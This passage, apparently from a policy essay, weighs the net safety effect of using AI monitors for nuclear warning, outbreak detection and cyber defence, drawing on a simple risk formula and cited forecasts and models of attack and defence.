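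The directive also separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement, whereas a single score combines the two. An estimated 60% chance of an attack deserves less confidence when it rests on one doubtful sensor than when it rests on several good ones. The directive's terms for likelihood range from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). This scale is too coarse for irreversible decisions, because "almost certain" covers chances of error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

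A source trail lists the evidence behind each claim. In Minab, a trail that showed the age of the images might have made a reviewer ask for new ones. It would not have revealed the analyst's note, because a trail contains only what the system used. To keep the trail quick to read, the software could show the two or three items that most affect its conclusion, with their dates, and how the assessment would change without each one.

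Alternative explanations are most useful when each comes with a way to test it. For the 1983 alarm, the software might have listed reflected sunlight as an alternative and noted that radar would detect nothing if sunlight was the cause. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people are less prone to automation bias when a system prompts them to verify its output independently. The list should be short, because research they cite also finds that explanations that are hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

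Stating the error rate plainly can also help. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first, they told participants what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, presenting this either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. Stressing the risk of error worked better. An alert labelled "wrong in 5 of 100 similar cases" may therefore get more scrutiny than one labelled "95% accurate".

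Track records need careful scoring when events are rare. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If one case in 10,000 is an attack, a model that always gives a 0% chance scores 0.0001. A model that gives every real attack 100% and every harmless case 2% scores about 0.0004, which is worse, even though it is the only one of the two that can tell attacks from harmless cases.

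An agency can get around this by also scoring a model's predictions about frequent events, such as whether radar will confirm a satellite's signal, a laboratory will confirm a flagged virus, or investigators will find a stolen password. If the model gives a 90% chance on 400 such occasions, the agency can measure how often those predictions come true to within about three percentage points. Good results would not prove that the model can recognise a nuclear attack, but bad ones would be a strong reason not to rely on it.

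The cheapest way to get a second opinion on an AI's threat assessment is to have officers record their own judgement before they see it. If they read the assessment first, it can influence all of them, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the AI is right. When there is more time, a separate team could work from different data, though this costs more and the team may not finish before leaders have to act.

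A language model can formally satisfy most of Directive 203 without being reliable, because it can list sources, caveats and alternatives for almost any conclusion. These may not reflect how it reached its estimate. The format helps people check an assessment, but they need the scored record to see how often such assessments have been right. Until a system has that record, its warning can justify aiming another sensor or retesting a sample, because these steps do little harm if the warning is false.

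## How to estimate the net effect

A monitor can give reliable warnings and still leave people in more danger, if the decision to use it also creates new threats or a new way to start a disaster. A simple formula puts these effects on one scale. It needs a fixed definition of catastrophe, such as an event that kills more than 100,000 people, and four numbers:

- *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the monitor.
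- *a* is the proportional rise in threats that the decision to use the monitor causes.
- *m* is the share of catastrophes that the monitor averts.
- *f* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that the monitor itself causes, for example by raising a false alarm.

With the monitor, the yearly risk is roughly:

*p* × (1 + *a*) × (1 − *m*) + *f*

The monitor makes people safer if the result is lower than *p*. Misuse raises *a*, while errors and attacks on the monitor raise *f* or lower *m*.

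### Two illustrations

Both examples use invented numbers. In the first, the decision to use a monitor raises the number of threats by 25%, and the monitor never causes a catastrophe itself. The monitor then has to avert more than 20% of catastrophes to reduce the overall risk (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). This threshold is the same whether *p* is 1% or 0.001%, so people who disagree widely about the chance of an engineered pandemic can still agree on whether such a monitor is worth having.

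In the second example, *p* is 0.5%, the monitor averts 10% of catastrophes, and the decision to use it adds no threats. The monitor removes 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, so *f* must stay below 0.05%, which is equivalent to one such catastrophe every 2,000 years on average. If the decision instead raised threats by 5%, the limit would fall to 0.0275%.

A filter for missile warnings might resemble the second example. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, describes 14 interrelated ways a nuclear war could begin, only some of which involve false alarms. If false alarms account for a fifth of the total risk and the filter prevents half of those wars, *m* is 10%. *p* already includes wars that the old equipment might start by mistake, so *f* should include only the errors that the filter adds.

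The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If the catastrophes the monitor causes would kill ten times as many people as the ones it prevents, the limit on *f* in the second example becomes ten times stricter, at one in 20,000 years.

### Counting only what the decision adds

The estimated rise in threats has to include only threats that would not exist if the agency had decided against the monitor. Published forecasts usually measure something much broader. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity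 risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The forecast concerns the rise in risk from AI having this ability at all, so it does not imply that *a* is 400% for an outbreak monitor, or that the monitor would have to avert more than 80% of catastrophes to be worthwhile. A health agency that reviews genetic sequences with a model already on sale causes almost none of that rise. A government that pays for a stronger biology model causes more of it, and how much more depends on how soon someone else would have built one.

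In cyber defence, a decision may give attackers a capability only months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that downloadable models took about 10 months to match the first systems that could find and confirm real software flaws unaided. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If a decision gives attackers a capability eight months early, and threats are 50% higher during those months, threats over five years are only about 7% higher on average.

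This reasoning has a weakness when several organisations use it at once. If five companies are about to release similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing to the risk, because the other four would supply attackers anyway, even though the five releases together cause the whole increase. A government that can set rules for all five companies should therefore estimate the joint effect of their releases, while an agency that controls only its own purchases should estimate the effect of those purchases.

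The estimate should also count only the harm that would have happened without the monitor. If doctors would have recognised an outbreak in time to stop it anyway, the monitor's alert should not count as averting a catastrophe, even if it came first.

Forecasts like these are also weak evidence for *p*. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast had been a good guide, later estimates should have been nearer 1.5%. But the median was still 0.3% in the survey by Parry and colleagues, which began months after o3's result and included different people. It fell to 0.2% when forecasters learned how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

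The experts in the earlier study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. By their estimate, these measures would cut the risk by 68%, so an agency should compare a monitor with other ways to spend the money, as well as with doing nothing.

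### Where the three views differ

The main views on AI monitoring correspond roughly to different values in the formula:

| View | Rise in threats (*a*) | Share averted (*m*) | Risk from the monitor (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI monitors widely and soon | Near zero, because dangerous capabilities will spread anyway | Large, especially if defenders start early | Small while people make the final decision |
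| Keep AI out of some warning systems | Large if monitoring becomes a reason to build stronger models | Small where leaders have only minutes to act | Possibly large in nuclear warning, and very hard to measure |
| Decide each use separately | Low for narrow tools, higher for general models with weak safeguards | Depends on whether people can act on the warning | Depends on whether people can check the output and undo the response |

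Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether attackers would get the same capability within a year and what share of real launches a missile filter discards. These questions have answers, even if nobody knows them yet, so better evidence should bring people closer together.

Evidence may not settle how much caution people owe one another under uncertainty. Two officials might agree that there is a 95% chance that *f* is 0.01% and a 5% chance that it is 0.5%. The average, about 0.035%, is below the 0.05% limit in the second illustration, so if one official goes by the average, that official would approve the monitor. If the other wants to be 99% sure that the monitor does not add to the danger, that official would refuse it, without either being wrong about the facts.

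Caution can favour using the monitor. Someone who assumes the worst about *f* should also consider the worst about *p*. If the yearly risk without the monitor were 5% instead of 0.5%, a monitor that averted 10% of catastrophes could have an *f* of up to 0.5% and still be worth using. An agency can also run the software alongside the existing system for a few years without letting anyone act on its output. This keeps *f* close to zero while the agency learns more about *m*, but the monitor protects no one during that time.

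### What the formula leaves out

#### Complacency and rivals' responses

The value of *p* includes the protection that people already have, such as alert doctors and experienced radar crews. If they become less watchful because they trust the monitor, the underlying risk rises. Rivals may also respond by keeping their forces on higher alert. Writing *c* for the proportional rise in risk from complacency and *r* for the rise from rivals' responses, the formula becomes:

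*p* × (1 + *a*) × (1 + *c*) × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *m*) + *f*

Small increases add up. If *a*, *c* and *r* are each 5% and *f* is zero, the monitor has to avert about 14% of catastrophes to break even. But *r* can also be negative, for example if a reliable warning system convinces a rival that a surprise attack would fail.

Criminals also adapt to monitoring, so a value of *m* measured in a trial may fall once they know about the monitor. In the mathematical model of cyber defence in *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), the more a defender invests in AI, the more an attacker can gain by finding ways to defeat it. The paper also shows that defence can hold up much better if signs of an attack on one system help defenders detect attacks on others.

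A shift towards defence also does not always leave countries better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because in the second case both states arm heavily and any wars are large. A monitor that reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off. The model covers the general costs of arms and war, so it is weak evidence about accidental nuclear launches.

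#### Effects that change over time

A single yearly figure doesn't account for delays. Suppose *p* is 0.5%, and a decision raises threats by 25% at once, but the monitor takes two years to build and then averts 40% of catastrophes. The yearly risk is 0.625% for the first two years and 0.375% afterwards, so the reduction offsets the earlier increase four years after the decision. If attackers learn to evade the monitor by the third year, the reduction may never offset the increase.

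#### Effects across fields

An agency that considers only its own field can approve something that makes people less safe overall. A cyber agency might pay for a stronger general model that lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophic computer attack by 0.02 percentage points. If the same model raises the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe by 0.03 points, the purchase does net harm. Benefits can also cross fields. Repairing a flaw in widely used software may protect hospitals and warning centres that the agency never considered.

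#### Who bears the harm

The formula adds up everyone's risk, so a monitor can pass the test even if it protects some people by putting others at greater risk. Bono argues, without a formal derivation, that a company's private defences partly redirect attackers to weaker targets. Companies would then spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about threats. The problem is more extreme in nuclear warning, where a false alarm could kill people in countries that had no say in the decision to use AI. A government could require a monitor to reduce total risk without raising any large group's risk by more than a set amount.

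### Published models of attack and defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software flaws, a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The average number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not is:

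*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose an attacker and a defender search independently for flaws in a program that has 100. If each finds 10, the attacker will have, on average, nine that the defender missed. The attacker will have 25 if each finds 50, nine again if each finds 90, and none if both find all 100. Giving both sides better search tools therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Missile defence may never reach a turning point, because interceptors sometimes miss and a defender can deploy only so many.

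The software model assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender patches 12% of those it finds, the attacker can still use about 80. Better search tools alone may therefore not give defenders the advantage.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap between them would help the defender, and there are now some signs of it. Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once (Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. The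 figures measure different things, and Bagnall's is one developer's impression of one project, so they suggest but do not prove that AI has increased the overlap.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests this more directly by asking ten models to find flaws that AI had already discovered. Together, the models found most of the flaws again, but no single run found them all, and the models differed somewhat in which ones they missed. Attackers with similar tools would probably find many, but not all, of the flaws that defenders find.

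Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is good evidence that *a* and *m* change with the amount of searching, so a value measured in 2026 may no longer hold in 2028. But the model covers only a single round, so it cannot represent the months between discovery and repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe also decline to draw conclusions about the risk of war.

#### Models of war and terrorism

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) models how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could lead to a war between great powers. One of its formulas breaks this path into steps, multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this leads towards direct fighting, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. For terrorism, the paper multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity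 of the harm.

Kempkey and colleagues judge whether AI would push each factor up or down, but not by how much. They think smaller wars are likely to raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, though the increase may be small. Their work helps identify what belongs in *a* and *r* but provides no values for either. They also warn that their factors can reinforce one another, or overlap so that the same cause is counted twice. For example, the spread of AI capabilities appears in both their war and terrorism models.

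It is hard to tell from the historical record how often dangerous moments arise and how often efforts to calm them fail. None of the dozens of proxy wars of the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. That could mean that dangerous moments were rare, or that leaders were good at calming them. The difference matters because it affects how much worse AI could make each factor. If efforts to calm dangerous moments fail 1% of the time, AI could raise the failure rate up to 100 times, but if they already fail half the time, AI can at most double it.

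Kempkey and colleagues also cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Since none led to war, the rule of three puts the chance of war per alarm below about 0.26%, with 95% confidence. At 144 alarms a year, that allows a yearly chance of war as high as about 31%. Eight years without a war give the same limit, even without counting the alarms. Confirming an *f* below 0.05% from the absence of war would take about 6,000 years.

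Researchers therefore have to estimate *f* from its parts. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) does this for the risk that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. It uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and estimates how often false alarms and US-Russian crises occur. As an invented example, suppose a serious false alarm happens every five years, a tenth of these alarms happen during a crisis, and leaders would launch in 1% of those cases. The yearly chance of war would be 0.02%. An AI tool that halved the number of alarms but made leaders three times as likely to believe the rest and launch would raise it to 0.03%.

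#### Estimates for biology and cyber attacks

Numerical estimates exist for some kinds of misuse, but they are very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic is 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI passes certain capability thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. The 90% range for the lower figure is 0.02% to 1.4%. For a monitor that averted 10% of these epidemics and added no threats, the highest acceptable *f* could therefore be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.14%. That range is too wide to help much with a close decision, but it could rule out a monitor with an *f* of 1%.

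In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divide AI's effect on cyber attacks into changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, their success rate and the damage per successful attack. If AI raised each by only 10%, expected damage would rise by 46%. The researchers estimated that AI increased the risk in seven of nine scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will help experts identify their disagreements.

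### What each field would need to measure

Health agencies could estimate *m* by recording three dates for every outbreak: when the AI monitor raised an alert, when ordinary surveillance detected the outbreak, and when officials acted. Researchers could estimate *a* for a new biology model by running uplift trials in which the comparison group has the best model that anyone can already download, rather than just internet access, so that the difference between the two groups would show how much the new model adds.

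Nuclear-armed states would have to release far more data than they do now. Barrett and colleagues note in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) that little public data exists on how often American and Russian officers have held warning conferences. Governments could publish, after a delay, how many conferences they held each year and how many of those took place during a crisis. They could also record how often AI changed a crew's assessment and whether the change was correct. Estimating *r* would require tracking whether rivals raised their alert levels or changed their launch plans after learning about a new monitor, which intelligence agencies may only partly be able to do.

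Cyber defence has plenty of data, but it does not show what caused what. Lbath and colleagues found that the surge of published vulnerabilities in 2026 hardly changed the typical time to repair a flaw or the typical time before attackers used one. Defenders may have absorbed the extra work, or attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale, and the records are not enough to tell which. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder.

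Researchers could test whether older, downloadable models can find each flaw that attackers exploit. If these models usually can, restricting newer ones would have prevented few of those attacks. The models should have to search the whole program. *HoF-Bench* makes the job easier by giving them the affected files. To estimate *c*, companies could measure how well their staff detect planted intrusions before adopting an AI monitor, and then every year afterwards with the monitor turned off.

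Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, but 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes differed in other ways too, so careful selection may explain only part of the gap. Researchers also need to know who benefits. Counting installed patches separately for large companies, small hospitals and local governments would show whether risk rises for any of them even if it falls on average.
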